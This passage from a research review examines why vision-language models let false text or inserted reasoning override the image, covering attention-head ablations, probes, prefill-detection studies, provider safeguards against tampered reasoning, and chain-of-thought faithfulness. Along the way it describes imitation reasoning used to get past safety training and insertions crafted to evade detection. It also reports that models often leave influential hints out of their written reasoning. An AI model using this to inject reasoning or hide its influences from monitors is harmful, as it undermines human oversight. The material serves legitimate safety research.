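An invented example shows why a test needs both kinds of hint. Three models each read 70 of 100 images correctly. Model A ignores every hint, model B follows every hint, and model C follows a hint only when it can't read the image.

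| Model | Correct with true hints | Correct with false hints | Correct if 90% of hints are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ignores hints | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B, follows all hints | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| C, weighs hints | 100 | 70 | 97 |

Suppose model A ignores hints, model B follows every hint, and model C follows only the true ones. A and C would score the same on a test with only false hints, and B and C would score the same on a test with only true hints. If most hints are true, B is also more accurate than A, even though a test with only false hints would rank B last.

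ConText-VQA has no true passages, so a model could do well on it by disregarding whatever users say. Lee and colleagues' test of instructions to GPT-5.5 has a similar limitation. When the model was told to prefer the image in a conflict, false notes overturned 41% of its correct answers, down from 77%. The researchers did not test the instruction with true notes, which had raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 71%, so it may have lost more correct answers than it saved.

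Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 examples, some with true text and some with false or irrelevant text. The training raised accuracy with false text from 51% to 83%. But it also made true text less helpful, reducing the improvement over the image alone from 7 points to 3.

A fuller experiment would use true and false hints that are worded the same way and attributed to the same source, including on questions that the model gets wrong from the image alone. It would record the model's answer and confidence before showing it any hint, and repeat some questions without a hint to measure how often answers change by chance. It would also vary how reliable the source is said to be and how clear the image is. A model that weighs evidence should follow hints more often when the source is described as more reliable or the image is blurred.

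Shapira and colleagues add that a model's decision to follow a hint should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the hint turns out to be true. If a caption comes from a source that is right 95% of the time and the picture is too blurred to read, following the caption is reasonable even when it is false.

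## Why earlier text outweighs the image inside the model

The tests described so far compare what goes into a model with what comes out. Other studies examine the calculations in between. Some measure a quantity inside the model, such as its attention to the image, and find that it is low when the answer is wrong. This is only a correlation, because low attention could cause the error, result from it, or accompany hard questions. Other studies change one component while keeping the image and text the same. If the answer changes, that component helped cause the original answer.

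### How text takes weight from the image

A language model updates the vector of every token in a series of layers, typically a few dozen. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the vector at the final position gives the probabilities for the next token. Each head scores all the positions available to it and turns the scores into weights:

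wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Here sⱼ is the score of position j, and the sum covers all available positions. Each new reasoning token adds a term to that sum, which lowers the image's share even if the visual tokens' scores stay the same.

In an invented example, a context holds 1,000 visual tokens and 100 text tokens, and an attention head gives them all equal scores. The image gets 1,000 / 1,100 = 91% of the attention. After the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning with the same score, the image gets 1,000 / 3,100 = 32%, even though its own scores haven't changed. Real heads usually give the image a much smaller share, but added text reduces it in the same way. A falling share therefore doesn't show that the model has started to treat the image differently.

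### Attention during long reasoning

*Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two models trained to reason at length, R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka. On 300 samples from a set of everyday photographs, the reasoning models gave less attention to visual tokens. They also did worse on a test of hallucination, meaning claims about things that aren't in the picture. Their longer outputs alone could explain part of the difference in attention.

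*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that attention in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking moved steadily from the image to the reasoning text over the course of the reasoning, as the arithmetic would predict. The researchers also split models' chains of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark expressions of doubt about the argument and about the model's reading of the image. Doubts about the argument peaked around the middle, while doubts about the image declined from the start.

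This decline isn't necessarily a fault, since it makes sense to read a diagram first and calculate afterwards. More worryingly, when the researchers hid essential details of pictures behind a mosaic, the models expressed more doubt, including about the image, but had only a limited ability to decline to answer.

### From the reasoning to the answer

Fang and colleagues also sorted image descriptions by whether the reasoning contained a hallucination. When it did, most of the final answers contained one too, compared with almost none when it didn't. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation above 0.96 between the hallucination rates of the reasoning and the answer in R1-Onevision-7B. Excluding attention to the instructions, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image while writing the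 answer, and most of the rest to its reasoning.

Fang and colleagues only sorted outputs in what they call a causal analysis, so a cluttered picture could have caused both mistakes. The experiments with inserted false steps are better evidence that errors carry over.

Ma and colleagues argue that fading attention does not distinguish reasoning models, since it also occurs in models that answer without written reasoning. They point instead to associative steps, in which a model moves from what a picture shows to what it suggests. GPT-5 labelled these steps and three people checked the labels. Hallucinations were about five times as common in associative steps as in other steps.

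That ratio shows where the errors are, but it is weaker evidence of their cause, because a step that goes beyond the picture is, almost by definition, likely to mention things that aren't in it. Ma and colleagues also made the model less likely to choose words about which its visual tokens were uncertain. This cut one measure of hallucination by 30% without directly changing the attention weights, so attention isn't the only thing that can be adjusted to reduce these errors. Attention may still be a cause, and the researchers think it carries errors from the reasoning into the answer.

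### Uncertain turning points

Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to find the moment when reasoning goes wrong, using samples from two sets of visual questions, in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Uncertainty was often high at words such as "however" and "therefore", where the reasoning can continue in several directions. Over 70% of errors came immediately after uncertain turning points, and errors were three times as likely around turning words as in plain description.

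If all of the text falls into one of these two categories, both figures can be true only if about 44% of it counts as near a turning word. The errors would then be spread over much of the reasoning rather than concentrated at a few critical moments.

Correct and hallucinated words differed most clearly in layers 11 to 20, where correct words came with more attention to the image and a stronger focus on the relevant regions. Qian and colleagues conclude that the middle layers fail to connect the text to the image. But a detail that is hard to make out could also cause the uncertainty, the scattered attention and the error. One of their plots shows the internal states of a correct and a hallucinated word separating after layer 11, but it covers only one pair, "Town" and "Sea".

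The models rarely corrected themselves. They reflected unprompted in 4 of 63 cases, and when the researchers prompted them to reflect, they corrected the error in 8 of 72. Qian and colleagues also found that attention to the image stayed low after a model wrote "Let me check". In VisualSwap, by contrast, attention nearly doubled after a similar announcement, but accuracy stayed poor. In both studies, announcing a check did little to correct the answer. More attention to the image helps, but doubling it in VisualSwap recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

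### A prompt that overstates the number

In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual attention heads that carry a false claim from the text into the answer. They tested three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on CountBench, a set of 491 pictures with known numbers of objects. They first asked each model a plain question, such as how many waterlilies there are in the image. For the pictures it counted correctly, they then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the picture showed. If there were three waterlilies, for example, the prompt might ask for a description of the four waterlilies in the image. A model that then described four had overridden its own correct count.

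When a picture had two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They followed the prompt in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when its number was only one too high. With more objects, they followed it in as many as 80% to 90% of cases, even when its number was far too high. One model described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

The models were also less confident in their counts above four. Confidence on the plain question correlated moderately with whether the model followed the false prompt in Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37), but only weakly in LLaVA-OneVision (0.10).

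Giving more weight to text when the image is hard to read can be reasonable. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) reports that models given only a text favoured the answer it supported in 92% to 96% of cases, but when given only the image, they favoured the correct visual answer in 69% to 91%. These models therefore read text more reliably than images, though a model that reads a sentence correctly may still have no reason to think it is true.

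### Switching off a few heads

To find the heads responsible, Rudman and colleagues switched them off one at a time by replacing a head's output at every position with its average over all positions. This removes what the head carries about particular words or parts of the image, but keeps the overall size of its output. They ranked the heads by how often switching one off changed the answer from the prompted number to the true one. Switching off the top head did so in 31% of cases in Janus-Pro, 39% in Qwen2-VL and 49% in LLaVA-OneVision.

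Finally, the researchers switched off several attention heads at once, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. Models of this size have several hundred heads.

| Model | Gave the prompted number | Gave the true number | Correct on the plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% → 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% | 76.9% → 81.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% → 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% | 78.5% → 79.3% |
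| Janus-Pro | 64.1% → 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% | 80.3% → 79.4% |

Removing a few attention heads almost stopped the models from repeating the false number, even though the image and prompt stayed the same. This is much stronger evidence that those heads cause the repetition than a correlation would be.

Turning heads off didn't always produce the right count. In Qwen2-VL, the share of replies with the prompted number fell by 53 percentage points, but the share with the true number rose by only 33. The share with neither number rose from 6% to 26%. With ten heads off instead of three, Qwen2-VL switched to the true number in only 3% of cases.

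The plain question contains no number for these heads to copy, so the heads could still be useful even though scores on that question stayed stable without them. Rudman and colleagues also tested prompts that stated the correct number. Switching off the heads made the correct number word less likely, by 18% in LLaVA-OneVision and 33% in Qwen2-VL, although Qwen2-VL became 14% more likely to write the number as a digit. The heads seem to copy both correct and incorrect numbers from the prompt, so removing them could also make a model less able to use a correct hint.

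### What the heads have in common

Five of the ten most influential heads in Qwen2-VL and seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision are in the first layer. The two models use the same language model, Qwen2, with different vision encoders, and they share five of their top ten heads, including the top two. This suggests that the copying comes mainly from the language model rather than from the way its developers connected it to images.

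A head's attention pattern doesn't reveal its role. In LLaVA-OneVision, the top head attends mostly to nearby text, as one might expect of a head that helps copy a prompt. In Janus-Pro, the top head attends almost entirely to visual tokens, yet switching it off made the model follow the image more often. A researcher who measured only attention to the image would probably have concluded that this head helps the model use the image.

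Switching off the selected heads also raised attention to the image elsewhere in the network. In the layer that changed most, the image's share of attention rose by 12 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision, 5 in Qwen2-VL and 4 in Janus-Pro. The increase was therefore partly a result of switching off the copying heads, and may not itself have caused the better answers.

### From numbers to colours

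Rudman and colleagues then tested the same heads on colours. They asked the models to describe, for example, a purple banana when the banana in the picture was yellow. Because they had chosen the heads using the counting task, colours better test whether the heads have a general role.

Switching them off reduced the share of replies that adopted the false colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Some of the remaining replies mentioned no colour. The share that named the correct colour rose from 1% to 79% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 20% to 70% in Qwen2-VL and from 15% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

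The effect carries over between two simple visual properties, but in both cases the false claim was a hint in the user's request. A false step in the model's own reasoning might act through different attention heads, especially if it is several sentences long and the model has already drawn conclusions from it.

### Whether the correct reading is still there

If a model follows false text, it may have failed to read the image, or it may have read it correctly and then failed to use the result. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, tried to tell these apart by taking the vectors from each layer and converting them into word probabilities, as the model normally does only after the last one. They then compared the answer from the image with the answer from the text:

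MDR = log (P(image answer) / P(text answer))

Suppose the picture shows a red car and the text says it is blue. If a layer gives "red" a probability of 0.02 and "blue" 0.01, the MDR is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive value means the image answer is more probable than the text answer, but both can still be unlikely.

When LLaVA-1.6-7B followed false text, the MDR was on average positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones. The main shift was towards the text in 85% of these failures, and towards the image in 89% of the cases where the model resisted the text.

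Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers grouped the cases. They counted a case as a failure when the model ended with the text's answer, so any failure in which the image's answer was ahead earlier had to include a shift towards the text. They also kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the image came with accurate text. The model may have taken some of those answers from the text, so this selection doesn't prove that it could read the image.

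Li and colleagues then mixed a middle layer's prediction back into the final one when that layer strongly favoured a word that had almost disappeared from the final prediction. Accuracy on their conflict questions rose from 42.4% to 49.5% in LLaVA-1.6-7B and from 75.6% to 77.4% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Some failures therefore contained a usable correct answer in a middle layer, but about seven eighths of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors remained, either because the correct answer was missing or because the method failed to recover it.

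### When expectation wins without false text

Patterns a model learned in training can also override the image. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones.

The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to read the count from the model's internal state at each layer. They looked at edited pictures for which the model had given the familiar number. In 49.8% of these failures, a probe at a middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 62.5%. The true count was therefore present in the model's internal state in many failures, but the probes didn't find it this clearly in the rest. A trained probe may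 also pick up information that the model cannot use.

Zhou and colleagues tested how the internal state at the last position of the prompt affects the answer in the 3-billion-parameter model. One layer at a time, they copied that state from the run with the edited picture into the run with the normal one. Copying from early layers had little effect. At layer 27 of 36, the effect on the score for the edited picture's count, relative to the familiar count, rose from 0.07 to 0.22. Most of that increase came from the layer's attention step.

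After the last layer, the effect was 0.30, which multiplies the odds of the true count by only about 1.35. The copied state could not have had a much larger effect, because the model almost always gave the wrong count for the edited picture too. The experiment shows where in the network the image begins to influence the answer, but not how to make that influence strong enough to correct it.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) supports the view that models often retain the correct reading of an image even when they answer wrongly. When models called a blue banana yellow, their internal states represented "blue" almost as strongly as when they answered correctly. Across seven models, the strength of this representation didn't predict success (a correlation of 0.20), but how far the correct answer led in the final layer did (0.85). The second correlation is expected because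 the final layer determines the model's answer.

Sometimes a model's reply contains the correct reading of an image, but its answer ignores that reading. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars. Even when told to list the possible cars first, the models still committed to a single answer in 10% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. Since models often don't follow their own accurate text, a general tendency to continue from earlier text cannot fully explain which statements determine the answer.

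### When an image overrides what a model knows

The image can also outweigh the text. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the" with a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With it, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across 436 such examples with pictures, the model favoured the commonsense word only 27% of the time. But the sentence did not state that the wolf was howling at the moon, so the image had to overcome an expectation, not a false statement.

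The researchers identified 20 attention heads that favoured the commonsense word and 20 that favoured the picture. When they strengthened the first group's attention to text and weakened the second group's attention to the image, the commonsense word won in 74% of cases. The opposite change reduced this to 16%. Similar changes moved the answers of Gemma3-12B in both directions, while changing 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

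The heads that favoured the picture gave 61% of their attention to it, compared with 29% for those that favoured the commonsense word. But the models didn't need the picture-favouring heads for seeing in general. When Ortu and colleagues suppressed these heads' attention to the image, both models did just as well on ordinary questions about which objects a picture contained, whereas removing the image altogether reduced their accuracy to chance.

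Most of these heads are in the last layers, whereas many of the copying heads that Rudman and colleagues found are in the first. This may be because the methods differ. Ortu and colleagues ranked heads by how directly their output favoured one of the two words, which tends to pick out heads near the end of the calculation. Rudman and colleagues switched heads off, which also reveals effects that reach the answer through later layers. The early heads could therefore pass on the text's claim and the late ones help determine which answer the model gives, but Rudman and colleagues did not trace what happened in later layers after they switched off the early heads.

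## Whether a model can tell inserted reasoning from its own

A model could resist some false steps if it recognised, for example from their label or style, that it hadn't written them. Three studies from 2026 tested for this ability, all using text without images.

### Which role a model assigns to a passage

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* introduces role probes, which estimate the role a model assigns to each token. A role probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal vector for a token and gives a probability for each of the five roles. Real conversations would make poor training data because text labeled as reasoning nearly always sounds like reasoning too, so the classifier could learn the style and ignore the label.

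The researchers therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, one for every role. The words are the same in all five, so only the label can account for differences in the model's vectors. (The researchers added random filler where necessary, so that the usual position of a role in a conversation wouldn't give it away.) They then trained the classifier on vectors from a middle layer:

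P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

Here h is the token's vector, and wᵣ and bᵣ are the weights and constant the classifier learned for role r. When the probability for the reasoning role is high, the model's internal state at that token resembles its state when it processes text labeled as reasoning.

The researchers applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had reasoned before each of its two answers. They ran the conversation through the model with the correct labels, with no labels, and with all of it labeled as the user's text. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to the original role of each kind of text.

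| Text | Correct labels | No labels | All labeled as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The model's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| The user's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The probe had been trained only on the effect of labels on neutral text, yet it recognised the reasoning almost as well without labels as with them. Style and label must therefore change the model's internal state in similar ways. When the two conflicted, style had the stronger effect. With everything labelled as user text, the probe gave the reasoning an average probability of only 2% for the user role.

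One conversation is weak evidence, so the researchers also labeled 200 conversations as tool output and ran them through four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The users' messages still scored 76% to 88% for the user role, and the models' answers 85% to 98% for the answer role. But this larger test didn't include reasoning, so the comparison of 85%, 83% and 85% still comes from one chat with one model, whose reasoning has an unusually clipped, note-like style.

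Rewording provides further evidence that style matters. Imitation reasoning in a user's message scored 79% on average for the reasoning role. After the researchers had it rewritten in more ordinary language, with the same argument, the average fell to 29%. They also used imitation reasoning to try to get past models' safety training, and it succeeded more often when the probe gave it a higher score.

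Their conclusion that the boundaries between roles do not exist inside the model is too strong. The probe could learn to tell the roles apart only because labels change the model's state when the text is neutral. The label still had a small effect when the text was strongly styled. In gpt-oss-20b, changing the label on users' messages to tool lowered their score for the user role from 99.7% to 87.6%. A probe trained on text whose style and label conflict might detect more of the label's influence.

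Labels also affect behaviour. In *Self-Correction Bench*, models corrected the same error far more often when it was in the user's message than when it was in their own turn. Those errors were mostly plain false statements, so the label may have mattered more because the style gave few clues about who wrote them.

In the video-question tests, the false detail appeared in the middle of otherwise genuine reasoning. Its label and style both marked it as the model's own, so on this evidence we have little reason to expect a model to recognize it as inserted. But nobody in this study applied role probes to a vision-language model, and the state the probes measure might differ when the context includes an image.

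### Detecting an insertion and resisting it

A model may have information about where a passage came from without acting on it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measures detection and resistance separately. A model detects an insertion if, when asked afterwards, it correctly answers that someone else wrote part of its earlier text. It resists the insertion if its final answer departs from the position in the inserted text, whether or not it reports anything unusual.

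The test consists of 1,527 everyday choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. For each of eight models, the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then had the model write the beginning of an argument for the option it did not prefer, cut it off mid-sentence, and inserted it as reasoning in a new conversation. In other versions, they inserted roughly the first 25 words of an answer, or a complete earlier answer followed by a request for a final choice.

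They scored detection by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of insertions detected + share of untouched replies accepted as the model's own)

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% when the researchers altered its reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing. Since it accepted all the untouched replies as its own, it must have detected about 35% of the insertions. It resisted the insertions in 48.6% of cases. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how detection and resistance overlapped.

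| Claude Opus 4.5, altered reasoning | Resisted | Followed the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the insertion | 24% | 11% |
| Did not detect it | 25% | 40% |

So in half of the cases where the model resisted the inserted reasoning, it didn't detect the insertion. When the opening of an answer was inserted instead, the model did the opposite in 28% of cases, going along with the opening but then correctly answering that it hadn't written it.

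Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. This may understate the connection, because four of the eight models almost never detected an insertion, so their detection scores barely varied. In the table above, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted about two thirds of the insertions it detected and under two fifths of those it didn't.

But the model was asked about tampering only after it had answered, so resisting the inserted reasoning may have led the model to detect it, rather than the other way around. In one case, the inserted reasoning leaned towards a saltwater aquarium, but the model answered "freshwater". When asked later, it cited this contradiction as a sign of tampering.

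### What gives an insertion away

To find out what drives detection and resistance, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its argument. For Claude Opus 4.5, rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.73. An increase of that size would raise a detection rate of 20%, for example, to about 54%. Rephrasing had no clear effect on resistance.

The pattern was reversed for whether the text argued for or against the model's own preference. Text that argued against the preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32.4 and the odds of detection by only 1.7.

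Much of the effect on resistance follows from how the researchers defined resistance. If the inserted text argues for the option the model already prefers, the model can only "resist" by abandoning its own preference, which it rarely does. Better evidence that preferences drive resistance is that the model resisted more often the more consistently it had chosen an option beforehand, while its detection of inserted text hardly changed.

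Style is the main clue for only some models. The two smaller Claude models also detected more insertions after rephrasing, but Gemini 3 Flash did not. Some models missed even absurd changes in style. When the researchers rewrote the text in pirate dialect, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 93% of insertions, but DeepSeek V3 accepted all 2,076 insertions as its own.

The result for altered reasoning may not carry over to reasoning in its proper place. Anthropic doesn't let outsiders write the beginning of Claude's actual reasoning, so the researchers switched reasoning off and opened a visible thinking block in the reply. When Claude Opus 4.5 explained why it suspected such an insertion, 97% of its explanations mentioned an unusual structure, chiefly the visible block. The block can't fully explain its suspicion, since published examples of untouched replies contain one too.

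Detection also depends on how well the inserted text imitates the model. When the writer of the insertion received five of Claude Opus 4.5's replies as examples, detection of altered reasoning fell from 34% to 6%, and detection of the other two kinds fell to zero. In a follow-up test, letting the model reason before giving its verdict raised balanced accuracy from 72% to 96%. The model can therefore do better than the 67.6%, but it would do worse against a careful imitation.

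In longer transcripts, models relied on clues that have little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to identify a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags changed how often Claude attributed those messages to itself.

These tests all asked the model about tampering. When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in ordinary conversations and only asked 14 models to continue, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only ones that ever mentioned it. Warning Claude Opus 4.5 in advance raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, but also made it more likely to reverse some untouched answers.

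### Why preferences are an imperfect stand-in for images

A model can resist an argument for the wrong preference just by returning to its usual answer. Nothing in the conversation settles, for example, whether indie games are better than blockbusters. But to reject a false statement about an image, such as a wrong count of the cups in it, the model has to look at the image again or still have its earlier reading available.

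Knowing that a count was inserted wouldn't tell a model whether the count is wrong, because someone else's count may be right. Detecting inserted text also wouldn't help when the misleading text is the model's own, as in VisualSwap, where models failed to notice that an image had changed.

Another test by Wang and colleagues used 331 statements and scenarios about ethics and the pursuit of power, which come a little closer to having better and worse answers. One scenario concerned whether it is acceptable to wake a niece for school. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted altered reasoning in 86.8% of these cases, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the alterations fell to 52.7%, close to chance. When an inserted answer called waking the niece immoral, the model reversed it but accepted it as its own mistake, describing its "first response" as overthinking. A vision-language model could in principle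 do the same with a false step about an image, but in the experiments with inserted steps, models seldom did so openly.

### How models react to their own text

Asking a model whether it wrote something reveals only what it can report. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a less direct sign of recognition, in how certain a model is about the next token. They measured this by entropy:

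H = −Σ p log p

The sum covers the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.06 if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01.

Five open models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, answered the same 20 prompts. Each then processed all five sets of answers and had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Since this held for every model, the result can't be explained simply by one model writing more predictable text than the others.

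The pretrained version of Llama, before the training that turns it into an assistant, showed no such difference. The effect was also nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training, the effect first appeared after training on example replies, and only for text with the assistant label. Later stages extended it to the model's own text with other labels or no label. This also suggests that labels can influence how a model processes text, at least at some stages of training.

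Part of the explanation seems to be surprise. If a model gave a token probability p before it appeared, the token's surprise is S = −log p. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that each new token changes the entropy roughly as follows:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

When a model samples text from its own predictions, surprise equals entropy on average, so the first term averages about zero. Another writer's text contains more tokens that the model considered unlikely, and these raise its uncertainty. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Shifting the model's internal state towards its representation of high surprise raised entropy, which shows that this representation has a causal effect.

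This kind of signal can easily miss a false step. The LogicGraph protocol, for example, selects false details for being unsurprising to the tested model. Even when a foreign sentence makes a model less certain, the model may still continue from it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the uncertainty but did not test whether it makes a model more likely to reject a false claim.

They also found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can report an insertion when asked, apparently by another mechanism. In one example, the user asks the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the inserted reply begins with "Haggis is". Across five topics, the model gave the answer "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the model's stored information about the user's question with information from a question specifically about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for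 four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

Replacing the information worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before it judged the answer's origin. The model must therefore make the comparison when it judges the origin. Replacing only the part of the information related to surprise or entropy did not affect the judgment.

The researchers interpret the stored information as a plan for the reply, formed before the model writes the first word. Some of the result could reflect a simpler check of whether the reply fits the question, since a reply about haggis suits a question about haggis. Such a check can't explain why the model flagged haggis in the first place, because haggis is a good answer to a request for any food. The model seems to have had some expectation of what it would have chosen.

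It is an open question whether a similar expectation exists for images. If a model has counted three cups in a picture before it begins to reason, it could compare an inserted "four cups" with that count. The models in this study are also several generations old, and the prompts were short and simple.

### Who can write into the reasoning today

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its reasoning, but prefill often fails on companies' servers. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of models and providers, covering 14 developers, and found 23 that reliably continued a reply someone else had begun. They tested only visible replies, so the result doesn't show how many would also continue hidden reasoning.

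On the older Claude models that still accept prefill, Anthropic lets customers write the start of the visible answer only when thinking, the model's separate reasoning, is turned off.

A false step can also enter the reasoning between turns. Many services do not store conversations, so the customer's software sends the whole history with each new message. Some return the model's reasoning as plain text and accept it again in the next request. The software can then change the reasoning, either deliberately or through a fault in how it stores or shortens old messages. The model has no built-in way to compare the edited version with the original.

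Anthropic's system makes this much harder. Customers can read only a summary of the reasoning, which a separate model writes. Anthropic sends the full text encrypted, and its servers decrypt it when the customer's software sends it back. If the software requested no summary and later puts its own text in the empty field, the servers ignore that text. The software may leave out some old reasoning, but it can't edit, reorder or partly remove the reasoning within the latest turn.

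On its most recent models, Anthropic also checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed, including the instructions, the available tools and every earlier message. If something has changed, either the request fails or the servers remove the affected reasoning and the model answers without it. Replacing an image in an earlier message should fail this check, which would block an experiment like VisualSwap that keeps the model's real reasoning. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

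OpenAI can likewise return reasoning in encrypted form, which its developer reference page *websocket events* describes as a way to continue conversations that the company doesn't store. Encryption keeps software from reading the reasoning and rewriting a chosen sentence, but whether a provider also rejects tampered or misplaced reasoning depends on its other checks.

A signature can establish that Claude wrote a passage, but not that the passage is true. If the model misreads a chart in its own reasoning, the signed mistake returns in the next turn. Signatures also don't cover text from outside, such as a web page or a document worded like a model's thoughts. Anthropic advises developers to put files only in tool results if users wouldn't expect Claude to trust them. Labeling text as a tool result may not be enough, though. In tests with the role probes, text in the style of a user or an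 assistant kept most of its apparent role under a tool label, although these tests used open models, not Claude.

If a developer finds and deletes injected text in a conversation, Anthropic advises also deleting every reasoning block after the point where the text first appeared. Claude then has to continue without that reasoning, including any sound parts.

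## Whether the written reasoning shows what decided the answer

A developer can delete injected text only after noticing that it had an effect, and the obvious place to look for that effect is the model's written reasoning. This reasoning is faithful if it shows what produced the answer, but it can be fluent, relevant and even correct without being faithful. Because nobody can tell from the text alone whether reasoning is faithful, researchers change something in the model's input or reasoning, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with the written reasoning.

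### The first tests, on text-only models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), added biasing cues to their prompts, such as a suggested answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention the cues. Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), ran this kind of test on models trained to reason at length, with hints such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. These models also often used a hint without mentioning it.

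Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), altered the model's reasoning instead of the prompt. They cut it short, added mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, and let the model answer again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the reasoning. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) summarises the results: how much models depended on their reasoning varied widely between tasks, and larger models were sometimes less faithful. In this kind of test, a model that adopts an added mistake counts as faithful because its answer follows from its reasoning, but when an image contradicts the mistake, the same behaviour means that a false step has overridden what the model sees.

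Later work has questioned what the hint tests measure. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any written account of a model's calculations is incomplete. They first repeated the earlier result with three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. They then replaced the reasoning that didn't mention the hint with three dots. In many settings the answer changed again in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the reasoning had helped to produce those answers.

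Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many replies to each question. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 replies mentioned the professor's hint was close to 0.9, while for the other two models it stayed below 0.5. They interpret this as a sign that much of the failure to mention the hint is just incomplete reporting. But if each reply has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 independent replies does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A user normally gets one reply, and the possibility that another would have mentioned the hint doesn't make that reply more informative. When the researchers hid the hint in metadata or in marks beside the answers, extra samples hardly helped.

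Planted hints may also be easier to put into words than biases a model picked up in training. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared an instruct model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on loan applications. Each model showed three biases that its reasoning seldom mentioned, including one related to race or ethnicity. The comparison covers only one task, but it gives no sign that training a model to reason makes it more likely to mention such biases.

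### Answers that settle early

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, brought these questions to images. They tested 18 vision-language models from the Qwen and InternVL families, 12 of them instruct models and 6 trained to reason, on multiple-choice questions about mathematical diagrams, physics and school science. After each step of the reasoning, they measured

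Pₜ = P(correct letter | image, question, first t steps)

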